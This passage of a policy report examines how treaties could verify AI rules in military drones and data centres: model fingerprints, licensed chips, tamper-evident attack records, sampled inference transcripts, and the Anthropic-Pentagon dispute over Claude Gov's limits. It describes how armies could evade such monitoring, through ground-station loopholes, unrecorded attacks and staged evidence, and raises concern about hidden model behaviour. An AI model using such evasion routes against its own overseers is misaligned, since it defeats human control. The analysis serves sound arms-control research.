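**Model fingerprints.** A fingerprint is a short code, such as a hash, that identifies a model. In the version that Harack and colleagues consider least speculative, both sides bring the drone to a facility that they have inspected and guard together, because if either side tested it alone, the other would suspect tampering. They check that the model has the approved fingerprint and load it onto the drone. The chip encrypts the model with a secret key that never leaves the hardware, and the two sides record the fingerprint of the encrypted version. Inspectors can later check that this fingerprint is unchanged, perhaps even on a wrecked drone, without being able to read the model.

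A chip might store an approved model and run a different one. For data centres, Harack and colleagues suggest sending the chip a random question that it can answer in time only if the approved model is already in its working memory. The chip might have about 50 milliseconds to answer, while loading a large model takes at least several seconds. This would not work well on a drone, because a small model can load within the time limit. A recogniser with ten million parameters may take up only ten megabytes, which a chip can load in about ten milliseconds from storage that delivers a gigabyte a second. The drone could also keep the approved and forbidden models in memory together. A chip that kept a permanent list of every model it loaded would be more useful, as long as the owner could not alter the list.

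**Licensed chips.** A licensed chip runs a model only if it has a valid digital signature from an agreed authority. After updating a model, the army would send the new version for approval and receive a new licence, so the drones would not have to return to the facility. Ansari describes a design in which a chip slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed when its licence expires, and notes that Intel already sells a product that unlocks features in a similar way.

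A licence that a state cannot get around is much harder to design when the state owns the chip and can take it apart. Ansari concludes that this needs more research, and warns that security features developed for data centres may not be as reliable in small devices, where researchers keep finding flaws. The authority that issues the licences would also have great power over the army, because the drones would stop working properly if it refused to renew them during a war. Ansari expects many states to reject any scheme that gives an outside body this power.

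**Binding an encrypted model to one device.** The strictest proposal would prevent anyone from replacing the model or copying it to another machine. It relies on a physical unclonable function, which turns tiny irregularities in a material into a secret key. Engineers would enclose the chip in this material, so opening or drilling into the enclosure would change the irregularities and destroy the key. They would then load the model, encrypt it with the key, and blow small fuses in the chip so it could never accept another model. Harack and colleagues do not know whether the enclosure would survive normal use. If vibration or a hard landing bent it slightly, the drone would stop working.

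The table shows how much of this exists.

| Proposal | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing the code | Reliable hash functions | A way to read a drone's memory that both sides trust |
| Emission monitoring | A study that detected malicious software | A test on a weapon whose owner is trying to cheat |
| Model fingerprints | Data centre chips that can report what software they run | A version for drones that the owner cannot fool, and a joint facility |
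| Licensed chips | Signed software and paid feature unlocking | Reliable licences for AI chips, and an authority that rivals accept |
| Binding a model to one device | Encryption and a design on paper | A working device that survives in the field |

Harack and colleagues estimate very roughly that, on optimistic assumptions, several years of focused work might produce the fingerprint system. They do not know of anyone who has built the hardware or facilities the system would need.

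Even a perfect system of this kind would connect the model only to the chip, so the army could still replace the chip with an ordinary one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses drones with a special processor that enforces agreed rules on the AI chip. It leaves open how to stop an army from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one when war begins, and how another state could check the installation without learning too much about the rest of the drone. Replacements are also cheap, as one Ukrainian targeting module costs $50 to $100 according to RBC-Ukraine.

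According to RBC-Ukraine, that module already has a lock that makes it work only with Ukrainian systems, so Russian forces can't use the ones they capture. A treaty would need a lock that restrains the device's owner, which is much harder to achieve than a lock like this one, which the owner has every reason to keep working.

### What it costs to block updates

A chip that can never accept a new model largely removes the software update problem, but it also removes the benefits of updates. If the enemy found a weakness in one captured drone, it could exploit that weakness across the whole fleet until the army bought new drones. Mistakes would also be permanent, so if the recogniser confused ambulances with army lorries, the army would have to ground the drones or accept the risk to civilians.

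Armies at war are unlikely to agree to give up updates, because they could then no longer fix their systems' mistakes. According to DroneXL, Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the air defences of Zaporizhzhia, told The New York Times that the Russians were looking for their system's mistakes so that they could fix them.

A compromise would allow updates after a joint test of each new version. If a test took two weeks and the enemy changed its camouflage every month, the army would spend about half its time with an outdated recogniser. The army would also have to show its rival every improvement, or trust that the testing method concealed it.

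The problem is much smaller within one country. A defence ministry can require its drones to accept only software it has signed, and can test each version before signing it, much as vehicle regulators can demand control over safety-related updates. The ministry holds the signing keys and wants the restriction to work, so it only has to guard against careless suppliers and units that modify their own drones.

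### Working through the drone

Suppose two rival states agree on two rules for drones that drop bombs: the recogniser must not mark people as targets, and a human must send the command to release the bomb. Suppose they have also built the missing technology.

The inspectors begin with the recogniser, which the army brings to the joint facility. A computer that both sides trust runs it on secret test pictures and reports only whether it passed. The two sides record the recogniser's fingerprint. The inspectors then examine the drone's design. The weapon release is in a verification zone, and its checkpoint accepts the command to drop only from the radio receiver. The recogniser is in a quarantine zone and can send coordinates but not commands.

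The next step is pairing. Technicians load the recogniser while both sides watch, the chip encrypts it, and the inspectors record the new fingerprint and seal the computer's casing. The army then takes the drones away. Some months later, the inspectors choose 60 drones at random, examine the seals and wiring, and have each chip report its fingerprint. If everything matches, they can be fairly confident that the army has not altered a large share of its declared drones.

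Checking the rule about the human requires much less of this than checking the rule about people. Inspectors have to examine the weapon release and its checkpoint, but they do not need to test or even identify the recogniser, so the army could update the recogniser every day without affecting the result. States that want a rule they can check would therefore do better to restrict what the recogniser is connected to than how it behaves.

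But the army can get around the rule requiring a human decision without modifying the drone. The drone sends its video to a ground station, where a computer recognises the target and transmits the command to release the bomb. The drone's receiver gets a valid command, so the checkpoint lets it through. The drone passes every check, although no human has made a decision. The ground computer can also be much larger than the one on the drone, so it could run a better recogniser.

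Harack and colleagues point out this loophole but argue that the rule would still restrict the army somewhat. The drone has to stay in contact with the ground station, which limits its range and makes it vulnerable to jamming. A fibre-optic cable avoids the jamming, but the drone can fly only as far as the cable reaches. The Molniya that hit Zaporizhzhia could not have used the loophole, because it had no antenna to receive a command. Under this rule, the wreckage of a bomber with neither an antenna nor a cable would be good evidence of a violation.

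The same limits make the rule unattractive to armies. They are putting recognisers on drones largely because jamming cuts the link to the pilot, and a drone that must wait for a human command is useless when the link fails.

To close the loophole, inspectors would have to treat the ground station as another verification zone and trace the command back to a button that a person presses. If the station receives its orders from a headquarters, they would have to trace the command further, into the network the army uses to run the war. Even an army that had reluctantly let them examine a bomb release would almost certainly refuse them access to that network. The inspectors would then have to rely on whatever record the army kept of who pressed the button.

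## Checking after an attack whether a human was in control

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) designed a record of this kind in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), because they thought inspecting the weapons' software would not work. They noted that a remotely controlled weapon might need only new software or a changed setting to start attacking on its own. They considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option, and expected armies to reject the necessary inspections as far too intrusive.

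A ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles would be much easier to check, because inspectors can see whether a vehicle has room for people. But about 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon, as Altmann points out in *Verification Is Possible* (2024).

Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed that a state show, each time it used a weapon, that a person had chosen the target and ordered the attack, rather than show that its weapons cannot act alone. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud 2014) suggests that a treaty could still ban autonomous weapons while inspectors check for human control. This avoids the software update problem, but inspectors can find a violation only after the attack.

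### The record of one attack

The scheme uses two kinds of recorder. The army keeps the black boxes, which hold the full records. Glass boxes hold only hashes and timestamps, and their hardware and software are public, so both sides can examine how they work. A treaty body, similar to the organisation that inspects chemical plants, collects the data from the glass boxes.

Suppose an operator orders a drone to fire a missile at an ammunition lorry. The times here are invented.

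1. The console's black box saves a record that runs from just before the operator selects the lorry until shortly after the order to fire. It contains what the operator saw on the screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes for the operator and the responsible commander.
2. The console's glass box stores a hash of this record and the time of the order, 14:05:09.0. Together they form a "use of force identifier".
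3. A glass box on the drone detects the launch and stores its time, 14:05:09.6, with a hash of the drone's own data. The army downloads the data themselves later.
4. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its identifier over the radio link to the drone's glass box.
5. The treaty body's inspectors visit periodically, check that the glass boxes work, and download their contents. The army could also gather the codes on a national server for the treaty body to collect remotely.
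6. Months later, the treaty body asks for the original records of this attack, hashes them again and compares the results. If they match, it examines the records to see whether a person made the decision.

The order of the two times matters because a command cannot cause a shot that has already happened. If the drone had fired at 14:05:08, the operator would only have confirmed an attack the software had begun. The identifier on the drone also shows that this drone was in contact with this console, so the army cannot later pair the shot with an order to a different drone. Comparing the times works only if the two clocks agree to within the gap between order and launch, which is six-tenths of a second here. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by more than a second a day, and jamming may block the satellite signals that would correct it.

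Even with perfect clocks, the times would look right if a computer at the ground station, rather than a person, had sent the command. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person. Their safeguards are the video of the operator's hands and a physical key for each person, without which the weapon does not work. But somebody could leave the keys in the console all day. *A-Tag* (2026) addresses a similar problem with digital documents, where malware can produce a correct signature with nobody present. Its system signs a file only after detecting a live person. On a weapon, this would show that somebody was at the console, but not what they decided.

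Rival states may also distrust each other's hash functions. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes using a Russian and an American function in parallel, so that the combination stays secure as long as one of them does.

### Weapons that destroy themselves

A drone that flies into its target destroys its own glass box. In Altmann's variant for these weapons, the drone immediately sends its data from before the attack to the control station, which computes and stores both hashes.

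Cheating is easier with a one-way drone because all the records are at the control station, and nothing independent shows when the drone began its attack. With a reusable drone, a forger has to make the records on two separate devices agree, and inspectors can examine both. A one-way drone also needs a working link close to the target, where jamming may be heaviest. Altmann lists the rules for such weapons among the work still to do. This gap is serious because many of the drones in Ukraine are one-way.

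### Sampling 50 attacks out of 1,000

The treaty body does not have to examine every attack. In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann wanted it to request records only when it had evidence of a violation. They later added the possibility of random checks, which would also put pressure on an army not under suspicion.

Suppose an army has recorded 1,000 attacks, and in 20 of them software chose the target, in violation of the treaty. If the treaty body draws 50 records at random, each has a 98 per cent chance of being legitimate. The chance that all 50 are legitimate is about 0.98^50, or 36 per cent, so the treaty body has about a 64 per cent chance of drawing at least one violation.

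This assumes that examiners can always recognise a machine's choice, and that the army recorded every attack, could not predict which records the treaty body would request, and handed over all the records requested. If the army could claim that records were lost, it would withhold the incriminating ones, so a treaty would have to treat a missing record as a violation. The table shows how much the result depends on the numbers and on two of these assumptions.

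| Change to the example | Chance of finding at least one violation |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| The treaty body draws 108 records | 90% |
| Software chose only 2 of the targets | 10% |
| Examiners recognise only half of the violations they see | 40% |
| The army leaves 10 of the 20 violations unrecorded | 41% |
| The army leaves all 20 unrecorded | 0% |

Sampling remains practical when the number of attacks is large. If the army had made 40,000 attacks, with the same 2 per cent in violation, checking 114 records would give a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. The glass boxes are a bigger burden, because inspectors have to visit them. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Ukraine used more than three times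 that number of Hornet drones in three months.

Whether 64 per cent is enough is a political question, as was the number of inspections in the test ban talks. It might deter a government that fears exposure, but it would be less likely to deter one that expects to win the war before anybody checks.

### Attacks that never enter the record

An army that wanted to cheat would leave the forbidden attacks out of its records. It could use unregistered drones, or drones with no antenna, like the Molniya that hit Zaporizhzhia. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem with undeclared facilities, but every weapons programme they missed was discovered or ended before it produced a bomb, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recounts.

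Attacks leave evidence outside the army's control. Altmann proposes that the treaty body interview witnesses and search the internet. It would be suspicious if a weapon reacted faster than a person could, or if a swarm split into more groups than the army plausibly had operators for. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, also suggests examining wreckage forensically. A drone's memory may still hold flight logs and images, and a drone that had no way to receive commands probably acted on its own.

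Kallenborn acknowledges that these clues have limits. Hundreds of drones may move together because somebody programmed their routes in advance, which is not the kind of autonomy that worries arms controllers. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators lack the reference copies of their software that they have for many commercial drones. Kallenborn regards the absence of a specialised AI chip as strong evidence that a drone is not autonomous, but an ordinary processor may be able to run a small recognition model.

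The treaty body could test whether the records are complete by looking for an identifier that matches each attack reported by journalists or witnesses. If an attack had no match, either the army had failed to record it or somebody else had carried it out. Matching by time alone would not be enough in a large war. An army that uses 110 drones a day makes an attack every 13 minutes on average, so it would usually have an identifier close to the time of any reported attack. Gubrud suggested that the records might also be linked to places, which would make false matches much less likely.

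Investigators today have only evidence from outside the weapon. In March 2021, a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. Kallenborn notes that Turkey's head of defence industries denied this use of the drone but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology. An authenticated record of the attack might have settled whether a human was in control.

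### What a press of the button proves

An authentic record can still reveal little about who made the decision. Suppose software marks a lorry as a target and the operator presses "approve" three seconds later. The hash matches, the timestamps are in the right order and the video shows a human hand. None of this shows whether the operator looked at the lorry or just trusted the software.

Gubrud and Altmann propose setting standards for the decision as well as the record. The commander must have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment", or hold fire. The operator must take an unmistakable action to fire, preceded by another to select the target if there is any doubt about which one is meant. Peter Asaro proposed similar standards in a statement that ICRAC published, including awareness of the situation around the target, enough time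 to deliberate and a way to call off the attack.

Logs of what was on the screen and how long the operator took can provide some evidence of whether a human was in control. An operator who approves an attack in three seconds may have been watching the target all morning, but 60 such approvals in an hour would be hard to defend. The treaty body would therefore learn more from the records of an operator's whole shift than from single attacks drawn at random. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes a system that requires users to click to acknowledge each report and logs the clicks so that reviewers can check that decisions were informed. Those clicks would be less helpful as evidence, because people can click without reading.

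The decision may also have been made earlier. If software has narrowed 500 vehicles to one before the operator sees anything, a record of the last minute before the attack leaves out the most important part of the decision. A longer record would include it, but would also give inspectors access to the headquarters network that armies most want to protect.

For the same reason, human approval may not make attacks much safer. CNA, an American research organisation, argued in 2018 from its studies of recent military operations that controlling only the "trigger pull" would not protect civilians adequately. It recommended safeguards throughout targeting, policy and testing. The scheme can still help to establish who is responsible for an attack, even if it does not prevent mistakes.

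The army could also stage the evidence. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains that investigators trust an aircraft's flight recorder because the crew neither builds it nor controls who opens it, whereas trusting a logbook means trusting the crew who wrote it. The glass box is like the flight recorder, but the army's black box is more like the logbook. If the army feeds a false video into the black box, the glass box will still hash it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes similar records for software agents, says the threats to such evidence include incomplete records, unclear human approvals, and mismatches between what a person approved and what the system did. The drone's data could reveal a mismatch if, for example, the operator chose a lorry and the missile hit a bus.

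iPRAW's *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), a four-page paper from the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, gives policymakers an overview of the challenges and possible solutions without proposing a verification system of its own. Harack and colleagues refer to it for the technical and operational difficulties of demonstrating human control, and for further concerns about schemes based on logs.

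### Jammed links and full memories

The drone receives the console's identifier only a few seconds after it has fired. If jamming starts in that interval, a lawful attack leaves no identifier on the drone, so a missing identifier does not prove a violation. An army could blame jamming every time an identifier is missing. Having the console send a first code with the order to fire would help, because the drone would already have that code at launch.

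If the link fails earlier, the result depends on what the operator had already decided. With the Ukrainian module that takes over steering after jamming, the operator may have picked the target while the link still worked, and the console can record that choice. A commander might instead order a drone to attack any tank it finds in an area within the next hour. The console can record this order too, but the software chooses the tank, which breaks Gubrud and Altmann's rule. iPRAW calls such limits on time and space "boxed autonomy". In a statement on human control, it said the limits may help a commander reduce the harm from a weapon's autonomous functions but do not make the weapon itself more predictable.

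Storage is a smaller problem for most drones. Two video streams of five megabits a second take up 75 megabytes a minute, so one-minute records of 1,000 attacks would fit on a memory card. Harack and colleagues are more concerned about weapons that operate for months or years without returning. One camera would record about 20 terabytes a year, and such a weapon might have several cameras and a radar. Keeping the data at a military base solves this but, they point out, makes it less certain that the files are the weapon's true operational data.

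### Secrets after the war

The scheme relies mainly on delay to protect military secrets. Altmann expects the treaty body to wait months, though probably not much longer than a year, until the records no longer matter to the fighting. This might work in a short war, but in one that lasts for years, a record from the previous spring could still show an enemy how well the drone's camera sees through smoke and how its crews choose their targets.

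The treaty body's archive reveals much less, but every hash in it has a time stamp, so a thief could still learn how many attacks the army made and when. Gubrud and Altmann go too far when they say that a thief would find nothing useful there. Harack and colleagues suggest ways to hide similar information about the size of a fleet. The army could send its hashes in daily or weekly bundles, or combine them in a Merkle tree, a structure that reduces many hashes to one. The army would then be committed to every record without revealing at first how many there were.

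When the treaty body opens a record, its examiners will learn things about the army's operations, staff and equipment that they do not need to know. Harack and colleagues would prefer a computer to examine the data and report only whether the attack complied with legal rules, but they expect this to be extremely difficult, partly because such rules are hard to turn into precise tests. Gubrud and Altmann would let the state reveal selected details. The army would then have to hash each part of the record separately, since a single hash of the whole record can be checked only against the whole record. If the army showed the operator's hands but kept the screen secret, examiners could not tell whether the operator had a good reason to fire.

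Delay also makes the checks less useful to the other side. Nitze's standard requires a state to detect a violation in time to respond, and a finding a year later may come after the war has ended. Harack and colleagues warn that states might trust a system with long delays much less, but they think checks made years later could still deter some misuse and strengthen international norms.

### Ready technology, but no trial

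The scheme needs less new technology than the other ways of checking how a drone behaves. Altmann says armies already routinely record their remote attacks, so they would mainly have to add the glass boxes and hashing, at a negligible cost compared with the weapons. Harack and colleagues agree that the scheme needs no speculative technology and only minor changes to how data move. They think the main question is whether anyone can judge the records without exposing the state's secrets.

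Even so, no prototype or trial was publicly known by early December 2026. In 2024, Altmann called for researchers to build the glass boxes, test the system in simulations and study systematically how a state might cheat. Hardware trials would follow with governments' help, as in the joint exercises that Britain and Norway held on nuclear disarmament.

Altmann considers political will the main obstacle. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) is also pessimistic about political will, arguing that verification requires both sides to trust each other while feeling very vulnerable, and that the period when these conditions existed, which began late in the Cold War, has ended. But the technical gaps also weaken political will, because a government has less reason to accept inspections if its rival can avoid them by using one-way drones.

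Even without a treaty, a defence ministry could require its own forces to keep the same records. It could watch the full video on the day of the attack and punish officers who failed to keep it. That would remove most of the secrecy problem, although the ministry would still have to work out whether its operators were exercising judgement or just approving what the software proposed.

For rival states, Altmann suggests starting with a voluntary version, in which an intermediary that both sides trust holds the hashes and confirms that a recording is genuine. A falsely accused state could then publish its recording of the attack. But because publication would be voluntary, states could also withhold incriminating recordings.

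## Checking AI that runs in data centres

The software that narrows 500 vehicles down to one before an operator sees anything probably runs on servers, not on the drone. Intelligence analysts and strike planners can use a general-purpose model there, similar to public chatbots. They may ask it to translate intercepted messages, summarise reports, check a fuel order and shorten a briefing. Only a few requests concern whom to watch or attack, so a rule about those requests has to apply to a model used mostly for office work.

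Most of the data-centre checks described so far concern how a developer trains a model. They reveal much less about how people use it afterwards, and compute thresholds do not cover inference.

### Why use is harder to govern than training

Harack and colleagues give four reasons why the deployment of models is generally harder to govern than their development. One is that people use models for many purposes, in many places and on many kinds of equipment, so the same output may be lawful for one user and unlawful for another. Their example is a model that finds weaknesses in software. A security tester may use its results to get the weaknesses fixed, while a criminal may use the same results to break in. Similarly, a strike planner who asks at what hours a building is full of people would get the same answer whether the plan is to attack when it is empty or when it is crowded.

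Inspectors also have to see more private or secret information than they would when checking a training run. The record of a training run shows how a company builds models, whereas an intelligence agency's requests to a model show what the agency knows, what it is trying to find out and whom it is watching.

A third difficulty is that a small amount of use can do serious harm, for example by helping somebody make a biological or cyber weapon. A frontier training run lasts for months, whereas somebody may need only one request to produce an unlawful strike plan. Inspectors may therefore have to examine a large share of all requests.

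The last reason is that most methods of proving that a particular model produced a particular answer take many times longer than producing the answer. If a proof needed a hundred times as much computing as the answer, an agency that wanted to prove every answer would need a hundred extra data centres for each one it used to produce answers.

### Plans and transcripts

To let inspectors check how a model is used, Harack and colleagues propose that the inspected party declare in advance how it will run the model and then keep a record of what the model did. The declaration, which they call an inference plan, identifies the model by its fingerprint and lists the chips that will run it. It can also prohibit certain topics, limit the computing for each request, and give different users different rights. An army's plan might allow 40 named officers to request target lists and block such requests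 from everyone else. Software could then check each request against the plan.

Even a plan that contained only the model's fingerprint and the identities of the chips would support a simple rule, such as allowing the army to run only models that inspectors have already tested.

The inference transcript is the complete record of one exchange. A minimal version contains the model's fingerprint, the request, the answer and details about the exchange. With the plan, the transcript and enough computing power, an inspector can rerun the model with the same random starting value and see whether it gives the same answer. A match shows that the declared model produced the answer and that nobody rewrote it afterwards. Harack and colleagues think exact repetition should be possible, though it would take effort. Checking a digital signature from the chip is faster but less reliable, and they consider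 only this type of check fast enough for large-scale use today.

The parties also have to decide when to check. Software that tests a request while the model is working can block a forbidden answer before the user receives it. But the test must be quick, and the inspecting party must put its secret test material on the other side's machines. Checks made later, in a separate facility, can be much more thorough, but by then the user has the answer. The parties could agree on a delay, as in the scheme for drone attacks, and each could encrypt the stored transcripts so that opening them requires both keys.

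Harack and colleagues suggest checking a random selection of requests, since checking every one thoroughly would cost too much. The army first commits to all its transcripts, for example by giving the inspectors their hashes, and the inspectors then choose which ones to examine. If they chose first, the army could rewrite any incriminating transcripts before committing to them.

### Finding one request in a million

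The rarer the violations, the more checks it takes to find one. Suppose an army sends its model 100 million requests a year, and one in 1,000 breaks the rule. The chance that 3,000 randomly chosen requests are all lawful is 0.999^3000, or about 5 per cent. Checking that many therefore gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation.

| Requests that break the rule | Violations in a year | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
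|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100 | About 3 million |
| 1 in the whole year | 1 | 95 million |

At one minute per transcript, one person could read 3,000 transcripts in 50 hours, but reading three million would take nearly 30 people a year. Random checks are therefore a good way to discover that an army routinely breaks a rule, but they are likely to miss a single violation. This may be enough for a rule against mass surveillance, which takes many requests, but it is much less useful for a rule against planning a massacre.

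The figures in the table apply only if examiners recognise every violation they see. If they recognise only half, they need twice as many checks, except in the last row, where even reading everything would give only a 50 per cent chance of detection. Software could read faster than people, but it would raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one lawful request in 1,000, three million checks would yield about 3,000 false alarms and three real violations.

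Some violations are visible only across many transcripts. An analyst who asks the model to summarise one person's travel and phone records may have a warrant. A hundred thousand similar requests may amount to mass surveillance, even though each transcript looks the same as the lawful one. Examiners would have to count requests across users and months to detect this, and would learn much more about the agency's work in the process.

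The table also assumes that the records are complete. If the forbidden requests went to servers outside the agreement, no number of checks on the declared servers would find them. Harack and colleagues therefore say that governing inference depends on strict control of the hardware, and perhaps of the models too. Chips could keep a permanent list of every model they had loaded, or the parties could limit where copies of a model are stored. Neither method can reveal anything about computing outside the agreement or do much about a model that anyone can download.

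Both assumptions are easier to meet within one country. A ministry's own inspector can ask which systems its analysts use, check the answers against the ministry's purchases, and ask to see the warrant behind an analyst's request. Showing that warrant to a foreign inspector would reveal a suspect's name.

### What commercial technology can already do

Some of the necessary technology is already on the market. In September 2026, Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling inference. The four ratings were the same ones that Ansari had used earlier for hardware:

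| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or expansion |
| Requires research and development | Important parts are missing and may take five to ten years |
| Speculative | The mechanism exists only as an academic idea |

Fifteen of the twenty are based on technology already in commercial use. The top rating means only that, so the result is less encouraging than it sounds. A company may keep excellent logs for billing or finding faults, but a regulator also needs to know that the logs are complete and unaltered. Ansari assessed that separately.

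The ratings rest mainly on evidence from four commercial vendors and the judgement of one researcher, who chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. A second person independently rated seven of the mechanisms, picked at random, and agreed on five. On the other two, the second rater was more cautious by one step. On the usual measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, the two raters scored 0.74 when small differences counted less and 0.53 when all differences counted equally. Ansari acknowledges that seven mechanisms are too few to settle how reliable the ratings are.

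Ansari then considered who might want to defeat each mechanism, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the model's developer, the deployer who runs it, the user, and anyone who fine-tunes it or builds it into another system. The mechanisms work when the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

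The difference comes largely from who controls the equipment. When a company rents a model from a cloud provider, the provider can record the requests and has no particular reason to hide them from a regulator. An army that runs a model on its own servers keeps the records itself, even though it is the party being inspected. The finding is consistent with Harack and colleagues' more hopeful five-year rating for data centres, which depends on equipment that states have yet to build. Ansari judged each mechanism separately and based the readiness ratings on what commercial providers do now.

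A domestic regulator could therefore start with cloud providers, which already keep records and can identify their customers. Inference is harder to monitor this way than training. A large training run has one customer who books thousands of chips for months, while inference requests arrive in huge numbers, many of them from other programs. Monitoring each request also intrudes more on users' privacy, and Ansari finds the law on such monitoring less developed than the technology. Oversight through cloud providers would also miss models that people run on their own computers, which the survey treats as a gap in coverage.

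### Two limits in a Pentagon contract

The company that supplies a model might seem well placed to check how it is used, because it knows the model well and can often monitor ordinary customers. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has put much of the evidence about military customers into court records.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used a special version called Claude Gov. Its terms allowed uses including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

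In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new platform, the department told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, and it refused.

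On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The department made the designation formal on 3 March.

### What the supplier could see

Anthropic had no means of checking whether the department kept to the two limits. The court found it undisputed that the terms were "a purely contractual limit", that Anthropic could not enforce them technologically, and that it had no direct view of how the department used the model. Anthropic could not read the department's requests or see the risk scores that a monitor in Claude Gov gave them, and the monitor could not block anything. The public version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

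Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) says the company could influence how its models worked for the department only before deployment. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, and Anthropic could not access it or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic had to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers tested before approving it. The department was therefore much better able to check Anthropic than Anthropic was to check the department.

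### The government's case

The government gave its written reasons in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The department, he argued, would then depend on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He also objected that the company wanted to restrict the department more than the law does and to have a say in operational decisions. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had told a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for permission for an exception to one of the two limits.

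Another complaint was that an Anthropic executive had asked a military software contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. A supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its model can do little except ask. The memorandum counted the question as a sign of hostility, even though Amodei had told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

The broader argument is that elected leaders, not companies, should decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said at a hearing in May that the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines". Two of the three judges worried about the technology itself. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical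 Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao as calling the model "a fundamental black box".

That concern is reasonable, since nobody can read a neural network and confirm that it has no hidden behaviour. But it applies to every supplier of such models. The California court noted that the government had conceded this and had retreated from its claim that Anthropic could secretly access deployed models. The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted.

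### The company's case

Anthropic accepts that the department may choose its suppliers and could have ended the contract, but it objects to the use of a law aimed at hostile actors who secretly sabotage government systems. Anthropic argues in its brief that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the department's terms instead of refusing them in public. The company also says that the government punished it for its public statements and gave it no chance to respond before the designation.

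The government's conduct supports part of this. Hegseth had threatened to use a different law to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have meant treating the company as essential to national security. After the designation, the department planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. On 4 March, the day after the formal decision, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

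### Two laws and two rulings

The courts have reached different results partly because Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws. On 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims about the first designation. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, had denied it a fair procedure, and had no adequate basis for calling it a supply chain risk.

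The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) handles challenges under the other law. In April it refused to suspend that designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against interfering with how the department obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September, they upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Hegseth, as secretary, was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology and that he had stayed within the law and the Constitution.

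On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not yet decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the second designation stands despite the ruling in California.

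Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not let it see how the Pentagon uses Claude. To check its two limits, the company would need access to secret requests, which would give the department a better reason to treat it as a security risk. A supplier's limit also lasts only until the customer switches to another supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many vendors who had never raised such concerns. Government inspectors with security clearances could read the transcripts with much less risk, provided they were independent of the officials whose requests they checked. A rival state could not rely on the supplier to check the limits, because a company that reported to a foreign government on its own country's military would be spying.

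## How regulators check automated vehicles

A transport regulator can keep a product off the road. Anthropic had no such power over the Pentagon, and no state has it over a rival's army. Regulators in Europe, the United States and Britain are using this power, or preparing to, on AI that runs on computers inside cars and lorries. Their rules apply regardless of how much computing was used to train the software.

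### A driverless lorry from approval to recall

A company that builds a driverless lorry to carry goods between two warehouses by motorway needs type approval in Europe, Japan and Britain. A public authority examines one design, and the company can then sell vehicles built to it. In the United States, the company itself certifies that its vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), checks afterwards.

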